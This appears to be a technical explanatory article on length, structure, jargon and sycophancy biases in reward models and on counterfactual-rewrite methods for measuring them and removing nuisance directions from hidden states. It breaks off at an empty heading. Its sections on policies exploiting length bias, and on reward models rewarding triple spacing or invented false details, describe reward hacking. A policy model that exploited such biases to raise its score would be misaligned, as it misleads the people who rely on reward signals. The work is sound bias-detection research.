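# Finding and removing verbosity and other nuisance directions in reward models with counterfactual rewrites

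## How a preference score comes to depend on length

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a score, a single number that stands in for a human judgement of how good the response is. Developers use reward models because training a language model on preferences takes far more judgements than people could supply.

The score also tends to vary with features that shouldn't affect it. Length is the best known; others include list formatting, technical jargon and agreement with the user. One remedy adjusts the reward model's internal representation without retraining it. Researchers rewrite responses so that only verbosity changes, record how the model's internal vector shifts, and subtract the part of the vector that lies along that shift before computing the score. Whether this makes sense depends on how the model produces the score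 and how length comes to affect it.

### Training on pairs

The training data are comparisons. For each prompt there are two responses, and an annotator (a person, or another AI model) has marked one of them as better. Nobody writes down an absolute grade. The reward model must produce grades that agree with the comparisons, and the usual link between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

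P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

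The formula uses only the differences between scores. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the fit. A single score therefore means little until it is compared with other scores for the same prompt.

Most reward models begin life as ordinary language models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the standard construction: developers keep the body of the language model and attach a small reward head, typically a single linear layer. The body turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. In the models that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examine, h is the final-layer vector at the last token (a token is a word or a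 piece of one). The reward head holds one weight for each entry of h, and the score is the weighted sum plus a constant:

r = w·h + b

For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels, leaving r_A − r_B = w·(h_A − h_B). If verbosity shifts h along some direction, it therefore changes the score in proportion to w's component along that direction.

### What the score is for

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 64 candidates per prompt. If length adds to the score, the winner will tend to be one of the longer candidates.

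The other use is policy training, where the "policy" is the language model being trained. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's parameters to raise the average score of its responses, minus a penalty β times its divergence from the starting model. At the theoretical optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where r is the response's score. Even a small bias in the score can therefore do damage. Suppose a padded version of an answer scores 0.1 higher than the plain version, and β is 0.04. At the optimum, the odds of the padded version against the plain one increase by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. Training may not reach the optimum, but it pushes the policy towards it.

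### Where length gets in

Annotators choose the longer response somewhat more often than the shorter one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often picking the longer response matches the recorded label. The two matched for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (human judgements of answers to open questions), 59.6% in Stack (StackExchange answers compared by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (dialogues in which a language model was prompted to write both a better and a worse response).

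Length is useful in training whenever the longer response is preferred in more than 50% of pairs. If p is this share and the score is only a bonus a for the longer response, the average loss is −p log σ(a) − (1 − p) log σ(−a). It is lowest when σ(a) = p, that is, when a = log(p/(1 − p)). With p at 63.1%, the best bonus is about 0.54, and it lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.658. The gain is small, but the bonus is very easy to learn. It vanishes only if the other features in h predict the annotators' choices so well that length does not improve the prediction.

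In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between reward score and length across sets of eight responses to the same prompt. The average was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, much stronger than the preference for longer responses in the labels would suggest. To explain this, they followed individual pairs through training. On most pairs the reward model's score difference stayed near zero, so it had learned little from them. The pairs with large differences were mostly ones where the longer response was preferred, and where the model was confidently wrong, the annotator had usually preferred the shorter one. Balancing the data by length did not reliably help. On RLCD the correlation only fell to 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%.

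Policies trained on these scores produced longer responses. On WebGPT the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain in score remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They then replaced the reward model with a score that measured only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of simulated comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, against 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO, though the simulated judges may themselves favour length. The length-only training must also have changed something other than length, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT.

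These results come from a single 2023 study of small models and three datasets, and should be treated as historical. More recent work reports smaller length effects. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chooses among five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen response is 7.5% longer than the rejected one, and score and length correlate at 0.31. The longest candidate wins 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise verbosity.

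### When length is a nuisance and when it is not

A good score can be related to length. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, contains more short responses among the rejected than among the chosen, but the paper warns against interpreting this as verbosity bias. The chosen responses come largely from big proprietary models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models, so the longer responses may be better.

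Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of information, using GPT-4 as the judge. They repeated an answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and it lost to the original more often than it won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when instructed to be comprehensive beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. They interpret these results to mean that length matters mainly through the amount of information it adds. The result may not carry over from a language model judge to a reward model, but the distinction between length and information is the right one.

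An example makes it concrete. To the question of what regular exercise is good for, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give this short answer: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." Here are two ways to bring it to thirty words:

- **Padded:** It is worth pointing out that regular exercise, when a person does it regularly, improves cardiovascular health, and that it also strengthens muscles and, on top of that, reduces stress.
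- **More informative:** Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress. Health agencies advise adults to walk briskly for at least 150 minutes a week and also to lift weights twice.

A good reward model may well score the second above the short answer. It has no reason to score the first above it. (Bharadwaj and colleagues' own lengthened version falls somewhere in between. It is wordy, but it also mentions thirty minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, which the short answer does not.)

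A nuisance factor is a feature of a response that changes the score but should not when everything else about the response is held fixed. For verbosity, the requirement is that r(x, y_verbose) = r(x, y_concise) whenever the two versions have the same content. Fein and colleagues set nearly the same target. They want length to make no difference to the score once correctness is fixed, but do not ask for the score to be neutral about length overall.

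How much length should affect a score is a judgement that can be made in more than one way. Bharadwaj and colleagues ask people to compare the same two versions, and their ideal reward model favours the wordy version about as often as people do, so verbosity may still have some effect. The judgement can also depend on the prompt, since Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best degree of conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. If a user asks for one sentence, brevity is part of the task, so a lower score for a long reply is not a bias.

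### Why a correlation cannot settle it

If every ten words in a collection of answers carry one fact, a reward model that counts facts gives each answer the same score as one that counts words and divides by ten. Both scores correlate perfectly with length and fit the annotators' choices equally well, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish the models. But adding twenty words with no facts to an answer raises the word-based score by 2 and leaves the fact-based score unchanged.

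Real data are less extreme but present the same difficulty. Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use completeness and conciseness as their example. Complete answers usually need elaboration, so few answers are both complete and concise, and estimating the two effects separately takes a great deal of data.

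Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write the contrast in the notation of causal inference. Let W be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. The obvious estimate of length bias compares averages over existing responses:

E[r | W = 1] − E[r | W = 0]

This mixes the effect of length with the effect of everything that accompanies length in the collection. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

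E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are a long and a short version of one response, identical in all other respects. Nobody finds such pairs lying about in a dataset, so someone has to make them by intervening on the text.

Reber and colleagues show how much the two quantities can differ. They took a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, whose output should hardly depend on length, and treated it as a reward model. Then they resampled the reviews, keeping the total at 9,374, so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The comparison of averages gave a growing estimate of the effect of length, although the classifier never changed, while estimates from rewritten reviews stayed near zero. On real reward models, the comparison of averages again gave much larger effects than the rewrites did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias"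 may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. One set of models can't support so broad a conclusion, but the results are a good reason to distrust any figure for length bias that rests on correlation alone.

A score can correlate with length without being biased by it. When longer answers contain more information, a score that responds only to content will correlate with length, and forcing that correlation to zero would penalize informative answers as well as padded ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) derives independence from length as a necessary condition for a score that ignores length, and stresses that it is not sufficient. Even the necessity depends on the paper's causal diagram, in which length is a spurious factor.

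A statistical adjustment of this kind is nevertheless common in the evaluation of finished language models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model both respond to each one, a GPT-4 judge gives the probability that the first response is better, and the average is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

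P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ·tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

They then set the length difference to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. This rate is much harder to inflate by changing how long the responses are. When they told the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard responses, and when they told it to be detailed, it won 64.3%. After the adjustment, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjusted ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of responses (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94). Some of the remaining gap of about ten points between concise and detailed may be deserved, since a heavily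 shortened answer can lose content, and the regression cannot separate that loss from the effect of length alone.

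## Changing only the verbosity of a response, and measuring what the score does

Researchers can measure how length alone affects a score by rewriting a response to be longer or shorter and scoring both versions, which form a counterfactual pair. The scoring is easy, and nearly all the work goes into making sure that the rewrite changes only the verbosity.

### Making a pair

The procedure has four steps:

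1. Choose a base response. Reber and colleagues take film reviews from the site IMDB and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Bharadwaj and colleagues have GPT-4o write the base response.
2. Tell a language model to lengthen or shorten it. In Reber and colleagues' wording: "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else" (or "shorter").
3. Check that both versions have the same content.
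4. Score both versions with the same prompt, and subtract.

Step 2 takes some trial and error. When the base response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so Reber and colleagues added a line to the prompt forbidding this. The step is fairly cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them roughly $60.

Sometimes the rewrite changes only the verbosity, as intended. One ELI5 answer says in three sentences that shaking a limb feels good after a stretch because stretching a muscle makes the opposing muscles contract, and shaking eases the resulting stress. GPT-4o's longer version gives the same explanation in six sentences, so a reward model that scores it higher is rewarding verbosity.

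The wording of the rewrite instruction also determines what the pair measures. Fein and colleagues ask for a version at least two to three times longer that keeps the same answer but adds explanation and context. That version could score higher because of the added explanation rather than the wordiness. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a method for editing reward models, treats length and verbosity as separate factors and uses a different kind of rewrite for each. Length refers to whether a response is longer or shorter, regardless of quality, while verbosity refers to unnecessary detail or repetition.

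Nobody has a fully reliable method for step 3. Reber and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, and they judge it by reading samples. A reader can quickly tell whether a text got longer, but is much more likely to miss a slightly warmer tone or a few corrected commas. A program can do part of the checking when the answer is verifiable. For example, Fein and colleagues lengthen solutions to school maths problems whose final answers are known. But a correct final answer doesn't guarantee anything about the explanation around it.

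Another option is to insert a fixed phrase instead of rewriting freely. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to propose features that a reward model may wrongly favour, and then tests each feature on counterfactual pairs. Some of the proposed features are exact strings, such as "Hope this helps!" at the end of a reply about Python code, and another is putting three spaces between words. In the search on political questions, triple spacing raised the score of Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, by 0.41 on average, while a language model judge almost never preferred the spaced version. A simple program can insert and detect features like these without changing any other character, so step 3 is satisfied automatically. The result is narrow, though, because a reward model could give no extra score for "Hope this helps!" and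 still favour every other form of padding.

For features that need a language model, Wang and colleagues use three rewriters from different companies, reasoning that their unintended changes will be less alike. They also tell the rewriters not to change the overall length or content much, and discourage proposals that would need major changes. These precautions exclude factors like verbosity, because doubling a response's length takes more than a minimal edit.

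They also found that adding specific false details to responses to questions about invented events raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the version with the false details only 16% of the time. A language model that has to lengthen a response may well make something up. If the score then rises, a researcher who hasn't checked the content will attribute the increase to verbosity.

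### Changing the prompt instead

Researchers can also hold the response fixed and change the prompt. To test for sycophancy, for example, they might add a sentence with the user's opinion and see whether a response that agrees with it gains. The comparison needs some care, because scores from two different prompts aren't directly comparable. Including a neutral response solves the problem. If x is the plain prompt and x⁺ the prompt with the opinion, the quantity to compute is

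[r(x⁺, y_agree) − r(x⁺, y_neutral)] − [r(x, y_agree) − r(x, y_neutral)]

Whatever the model adds for each prompt drops out inside the brackets.

A more drastic change is to pair a response with a prompt it doesn't answer. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) does this with maths problems to learn how much the score depends on the question. It shuffles the questions among the solutions, cuts questions short, or replaces their numbers with random ones, and measures how far the scores move.

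The same trick can isolate the part of a verbosity effect that has nothing to do with the question. Take the verbose and the concise version of a response, and score both with an unrelated prompt x̃:

r(x̃, y_verbose) − r(x̃, y_concise)

When both versions are paired with an unrelated prompt, neither answers it, so the longer one can't score higher by answering more fully. If the gap averages 0.5 with the original prompts and 0.3 with unrelated ones, one could read the 0.3 as the effect of length regardless of the question. (RRM, a retraining method, also targets preferences that don't depend on the prompt.) I would be wary of taking the 0.3 literally, though, because mismatched prompts and responses are unlike most of a reward model's training data. If the model scores all of them very low, the gap may shrink for that reason alone.

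### The average effect and its assumptions

With n pairs, the estimate of the average effect of verbosity on the score is

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ [r(x_i, y_i,verbose) − r(x_i, y_i,concise)]

Reber and colleagues estimate the average treatment effect, E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))]. They also compute the average separately for responses that were originally long and those that were originally short. The overall effect is the mean of these two averages, weighted by the number of responses in each group. The two averages can differ a lot, for example if padding a short response raises its score but trimming a long one doesn't lower its score.

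Reward scores have no natural unit. Reber and colleagues therefore report standardised differences, and Bharadwaj and colleagues count the share of pairs in which the perturbed version scores higher. These two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If the longer version scores 0.1 higher in 60 of 100 pairs and 1.0 lower in the other 40, it scores higher 60% of the time, but the average effect is −0.34.

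τ̂ measures the effect of verbosity only if certain assumptions hold. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list the assumptions for estimating causal effects from preference labels, and two of them are easy to satisfy here. The first is that the observed outcome belongs to the text in question, which a researcher can ensure by running the reward model on that text. The second is that nothing influences both which texts an annotator sees and what that annotator prefers. This holds because no annotator is involved in scoring a pair.

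Their remaining assumption, latent positivity, is harder to satisfy because it requires every combination of the relevant features to be possible, and some complete answers have no concise version. The average effect then covers only responses that someone can lengthen or shorten without changing the content. The rewrites must also match the originals in everything except verbosity.

The average also depends on the set of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides, but not on 512 prompts from a broad mixture. Something similar could easily happen with length. If each task has its own best length, lengthening raises the scores of responses that are too short and lowers the scores of those that are too long, so τ̂ could be zero even though the score changed in every pair.

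### Why a single rewrite gives a biased answer

A language model told to change one thing about a response usually also changes other things. For example, GPT-4o corrects typos in almost every rewrite, whatever the instruction. These unintended changes are called rewrite artefacts, and their effect on the estimate is easy to work out.

Suppose the score is the sum r = f(W, Z) + g(ξ). W is again 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. Z is everything the rewriter leaves unchanged, such as the topic, and ξ is the incidental features it may change, such as spelling. The effect of length is f(1, Z) − f(0, Z). Let ξ′ be the incidental features after one rewrite.

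For a short original, the comparison is the lengthened version minus the original:

effect + [g(ξ′) − g(ξ)]

For a long original, it is the original minus the shortened version:

effect − [g(ξ′) − g(ξ)]

If tidying up a text raises its score by c points, the estimate is too high by c for short originals and too low by c for long ones. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the dataset has equal numbers of long and short responses and both groups are equally untidy. Otherwise, the average also includes some of the effect of tidying.

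One of Reber and colleagues' ELI5 samples is a short answer about the history of first-person shooter games, carelessly typed and with few capital letters. The reward model ArmoRM gives it 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version gets 0.155, but it is also properly capitalised and punctuated, so we can't tell from these two scores how much of the 0.038 gain is due to length.

### Rewriting the rewrite

RATE, Reber and colleagues' method, sends the rewritten response back to the language model with the opposite instruction and compares the scores of the two rewrites. The estimate doesn't use the original response's score. In the example above, GPT-4o shortened its own longer version. The result scored 0.147, compared with 0.155 for the longer version, so the gain from length is about 0.007 (calculated before rounding). The rest of the 0.038 gain came from something else, presumably the tidying.

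In general, write Re(y, 1) for "make y longer" and Re(y, 0) for "make y shorter". The estimate for one response is

- r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y was short
- r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) if y was long

Take the long original. Its first rewrite has incidental features ξ′ and its second has ξ″, so the difference is

[f(1, Z) + g(ξ″)] − [f(0, Z) + g(ξ′)] = effect + g(ξ″) − g(ξ′)

If ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, g(ξ′) and g(ξ″) have the same expected value, so they cancel in the average over many responses and leave only the effect. The same holds when the original is short. Reber and colleagues use this to prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The artefacts only have to be equally likely in both rewrites, not identical.

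Reber and colleagues print eight randomly drawn ELI5 responses with all three scores. Averaged over the eight, the estimated length effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE. The second rewrite therefore removes nearly all of the apparent effect in this sample, though eight responses are far too few to show how length affects ArmoRM's scores in general.

### When the artefacts don't cancel

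The proof assumes that the artefacts don't depend on whether the instruction was to lengthen or to shorten, and that they add to the score independently of length and content. Reber and colleagues use these assumptions to show that rewriting can give a valid causal estimate. They present them as sufficient conditions, not as a description of how language models behave.

For length, the main concern is the first assumption. Models tend to add facts when they lengthen a text and drop facts when they shorten one. The longer text in each pair then contains more information, whichever came first. If the extra information raises the score by d points, RATE overestimates the effect of verbosity by d in both cases, and averaging over more responses doesn't reduce this error.

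Loss of content can also distort the estimate in the other direction. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples for helpfulness, the original text summarizes treatment options for anxiety and scores 0.164. GPT-4o was told to make it unhelpful and reduced it to "There are pills and talking." (0.047). When told to make that helpful again, GPT-4o could not recover the lost content and asked the user for more details about the pills (0.040). RATE compares the last two texts, so for this sample it estimates that helpfulness slightly lowers the score.

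Artefacts may also build up from one rewrite to the next. The proof treats ξ′ and ξ″ as independent draws from the same distribution. This is reasonable for typos, since a text without typos can't be corrected further, but less so for tone if each rewrite makes the text a little more formal. Suppose each rewrite adds c points to the score. RATE compares a text rewritten twice with one rewritten once, so its estimate is too high by c for long originals and too low by c for short ones.

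The second assumption fails if, for example, correct spelling raises the score more in a long response than in a short one. RATE then still measures the effect of length among texts that GPT-4o has polished, but this may differ from the effect among the original responses.

Liu and colleagues deal with artefacts differently. For verbosity, they subtract a matched control, a second rewrite meant to leave the verbosity unchanged. Both texts have been through the rewriter once, so a build-up of artefacts is no longer a problem, but facts added during lengthening still are. Their model of the hidden state also has a separate component for changes common to all kinds of rewrites. Afterwards they check, among other things, whether lengthening and shortening produce roughly equal and opposite changes, and whether the change resembles the difference between naturally longer and shorter responses.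 These checks don't feed back into the method, so a failed check would only warn the researcher.

*RewardExplainer* (2026), which generates explanations of a reward model's choices, also uses a two-way test. It counts an explanation as a potential bias only if the explanation passes counterfactual tests in both directions and the reward model's choice contradicts a clear human preference. Requiring both directions is sensible because an artefact that always raises the score will support the explanation in one direction and contradict it in the other.

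### How RATE performed in tests

The version of RATE published at ICML 2025 includes three tests in which the researchers control the correlations in the data.

In the most telling experiment, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. Reber and colleagues then added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words rose, the plain comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate both showed an increasingly negative "effect" of starting with a vowel, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero. In one example with typos in 30% of the words, the original scored −7.6, its rewrite −5.6 and the rewrite of the rewrite −5.6. The estimated effect of the initial vowel is therefore −2.0 with a single rewrite and 0 with RATE.

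The two rewrite estimates also differed in the test with the sentiment classifier for film reviews. As long reviews became more likely to be positive, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards, while RATE didn't change. The last test used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, to estimate how much helpfulness raises ArmoRM's score. The true effect is unknown, but it shouldn't change when the researchers resample the data so that helpfulness and complexity are correlated. The estimate from comparing averages rose steadily, while both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, and RATE varied less.

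These are good tests of whether RATE resists correlations in the data, but weak tests of how it handles added information. Rewrites in both directions correct typos, so the method ought to work in that case. The sentiment classifier measures whether a review is positive, not how informative it is, so extra facts in the longer versions probably would not have affected its score. A reward model does respond to information, and the paper has no comparable test with a known answer for that case.

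Reber and colleagues compared FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM with a model NCSOFT designed to correct several of its biases, including length bias. The RATE estimates showed a smaller improvement on length than the comparison of averages suggested, and the corrected model may have started to penalise complexity. If so, NCSOFT partly fixed a correlation and introduced a new bias.

### Five factors and a human comparison

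A reward model that scores the longer version higher isn't necessarily wrong, since people might prefer that version too. Bharadwaj and colleagues (ICLR 2026) therefore compared the preferences of reward models and people on the same pairs. They studied five factors: length, structure (formatting as a list), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones).

They used 100 questions for each factor. The questions for length, structure and jargon are single sentences from Chatbot Arena. Sycophancy requires the user to have an opinion, so they generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions are about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the factor, then rewrote that version to weaken it. As in RATE, the two rewrites form the pair,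 with the first as the "perturbed" version and the second as the base.

Three people judged each pair, choosing one version or a tie, and the majority decided. Online workers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the factors. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these needed expert knowledge, though judges who didn't know the hypothesis would be preferable.

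Two measurements follow. The *skew* is the share of pairs in which the perturbed version gets the higher score. The *miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently:

Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[r(x_i, y_i,perturbed) > r(x_i, y_i,base)]

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ 1[model's choice on pair i ≠ majority's choice on pair i]

A reward model can choose the perturbed version as often as people do and still choose it in the wrong pairs, so an ideal model would match people's skew and also have zero miscalibration.

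The results below are averages over four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, before the fine-tuning that Bharadwaj and colleagues try later. The last column is calculated from their reported agreement rates. The upper limit for length follows from the average miscalibration of 39.4% over all five factors.

| Factor | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration | Pairs with a unanimous vote |
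|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | 40 of 95 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% | 29 of 91 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | above 50% | 56 of 98 |
| Sycophancy | below people's | about 50% | 40.6% | 19 of 85 |

Reward models nearly always choose the list, but so do people, which makes the factor with the largest skew the least worrying. Reward models choose the sycophantic version, if anything, less often than people do, yet they still disagree with the human majority on two in five sycophancy pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and these chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

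Jargon and vagueness look worst, but the pairs for these two factors are also less clean. The instruction to add jargon doesn't include keeping everything else the same. For vagueness, the second instruction is to add depth on the single most relevant aspect at roughly the same length, not to reverse the first, so the base version gains content that the vague one never had. In the paper's example, the vague version is also broken up into labelled points, while the base is ordinary prose. Since these reward models favour structure so strongly, some of the 61% may be a preference for structure. The human majority saw the same formatting and preferred the prose, so the models' choice still looks like a mistake, though perhaps one caused by structure rather than vagueness.

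To find out where the skews come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons from the training data that all four reward models share. When only one response was a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Preferences of this size in the labels can become much stronger in the model. On the constructed pairs, the correlation between the strength of a factor and being chosen averages +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

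### The results for length

People preferred the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority (33.7%). The reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. With 89 pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points either way, so the 26-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

Extra content doesn't easily explain the gap either. GPT-4o was told to make the response longer and "change *nothing* else", but it may have added some facts anyway. The human raters saw the same facts, however, and still mostly chose the shorter version. To defend the reward models, one would have to argue that they score the added information correctly and that people undervalue it. That is possible with tired online workers, but I don't think it's the likelier explanation.

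The pair-by-pair disagreement between the reward models and the human majority is harder to interpret. It must be at least 26%, the difference between how often the models and people preferred the longer version, and it is below 44% in the table. If the models had picked the longer version 60.1% of the time regardless of which version people preferred in each pair, they would have disagreed with the majority on about 53% of pairs. The actual rate is lower, so the models follow human judgement to some extent, though they also tend to favour longer responses.

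The human judgements of length are unreliable. All three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs, the lowest rate for any factor. If they had chosen at random between the two versions and a tie, they would have agreed on about one in seven of the pairs that produced a majority, which is nearly the same rate. The votes weren't random, because the shorter version won 59 of the 89 pairs, but another three people would probably have reversed many individual verdicts. This inflates the miscalibration for length, since a reward model can't match a verdict that is partly noise. The skews are averages over all the pairs, so noise affects them much less, and the comparison of 60.1% with 33.7% is the better evidence of a length bias.

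It is less clear how widely that evidence applies, because the questions are single English sentences and all four reward models were trained on the same preference data. In that data, the correlation between length and the annotators' choices was about the same as in the human judgements of the constructed pairs, so the labels don't seem to favour length in any obvious way. The paper explains the bias by saying that training amplifies small imbalances in the data, which fits structure and jargon better than length.

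## Estimating a nuisance direction or subspace from the pairs

The score difference within a counterfactual pair shows how much a reward model favours the verbose version, but not which part of the hidden state is responsible. To find out, researchers record the hidden state for both versions and subtract. For pair i, the pair difference is

δ_i = h(x_i, y_i,verbose) − h(x_i, y_i,concise)

and w·δ_i is the familiar score difference. Stacked on top of each other, the pair differences form a matrix D with one row per pair and one column per entry of h. A reward model with 7 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 columns, while Fein and colleagues build most of their directions from about 500 examples per dataset.

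Each row combines the effect of verbosity with the effects of any other differences between the two texts. The estimators below all estimate what the rows have in common, but they give different results when the effect of verbosity varies across prompts.

As a toy example of the disagreement, suppose only two entries of h change with verbosity. Half of the prompts ask for an explanation, and for these the verbose version shifts the two entries by (3, 1). The other half ask for code, and the shift is (3, −1).

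### The mean difference

The simplest estimator averages the rows and scales the result to length 1:

p = δ̄ / ‖δ̄‖, where δ̄ = (1/n) Σ δ_i

Fein and colleagues use an equivalent form, subtracting the average hidden state of the concise responses from that of the verbose ones. If verbosity shifts every response by the same vector, the mean difference converges to that vector as the number of pairs n grows, with error proportional to 1/√n.

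In the toy example the average is (3, 0), so p = (1, 0). This direction captures the larger part of the shift but misses the second entry. If w has a weight of 0.5 on the second entry, removing p leaves a bonus of 0.5 for verbose explanations and a penalty of 0.5 for verbose code. These average to zero, so a researcher who checks only the average effect will think the correction worked. If the shifts are opposite, such as (2, 0) for explanations and (−2, 0) for code, the mean difference is zero and gives no direction.

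The formula also works without matched pairs. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 293 prompts and compared the two longest with the two shortest. This avoids rewrite artefacts, but it brings back the problem that long responses differ from short ones in more than length.

### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition of D looks for the direction along which the pair differences are largest, whatever their sign:

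v₁ = the unit vector v that maximises Σ (δ_i·v)²

The second singular vector v₂ does the same among the directions at right angles to v₁, and so on. The first k of them span a nuisance subspace. Equivalently, they are the leading eigenvectors of

S = (1/n) Σ δ_i δ_iᵀ

If the shift is the same for every response, v₁ lies along the mean difference and the other singular vectors contain only noise. In the toy example, v₁ = (1, 0) accounts for 90% of the total squared length and v₂ = (0, 1) for the other 10%, so together they capture the whole effect of verbosity. Opposite shifts add up instead of cancelling, because the formula squares them. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so one has to look at the individual projections to see which way verbosity shifts each response.

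The result also depends on whether the software subtracts the mean first. S is the sum of δ̄δ̄ᵀ and the covariance matrix of the pair differences. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean, so it uses only the covariance matrix. In the toy example, PCA would return (0, 1), the direction in which the two kinds of prompt differ, and miss the main effect.

Large changes unrelated to verbosity distort singular vectors more easily than the mean difference. Suppose verbosity shifts h by 1 in one direction for every response, while careless rewriting changes the content and shifts h by +2 or −2, equally often, along another. The leading singular vector is then the content direction, whereas the content changes cancel in the mean difference.

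Speaker recognition has an older version of this method. A program has to recognise a voice over a landline or a mobile phone, even though the channel changes the recording. Around 2005, Alex Solomonoff, William Campbell and colleagues developed nuisance attribute projection to do this. It compares recordings of the same speaker over different channels and finds the projection that brings them closest together on average. With squared distance, this projection removes the leading eigenvectors of a matrix like S, built from differences between channels instead of differences in verbosity. These pairs have no artefacts from a rewriter, but two recordings of one person can differ in much more than the channel.

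### Covariance with a measured attribute

A third estimator needs no pairs, only a measurement z of the attribute in each response, such as its word count:

C = (1/n) Σ (h_i − h̄)(z_i − z̄)

If z is 1 for verbose responses and 0 for concise ones, C equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the two group means, where q is the share of verbose responses. C therefore points in the same direction as the mean difference. If z is a graded measurement, responses with extreme values get more weight. Like the mean difference, C is a single average direction, so opposite shifts on different prompts cancel.

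C is useful because w·C is exactly the covariance between the score and the attribute. But like any correlation in natural data, C can be confounded. If longer responses are also better informed, C points partly towards information.

Liu and colleagues use this estimator but replace the word count with a learned measurement, z_a(h), trained to track attribute a. They use rewrites to help train the measurement, but they compute the covariance from natural responses, so it can also reflect other features that occur with the attribute in those responses.

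### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

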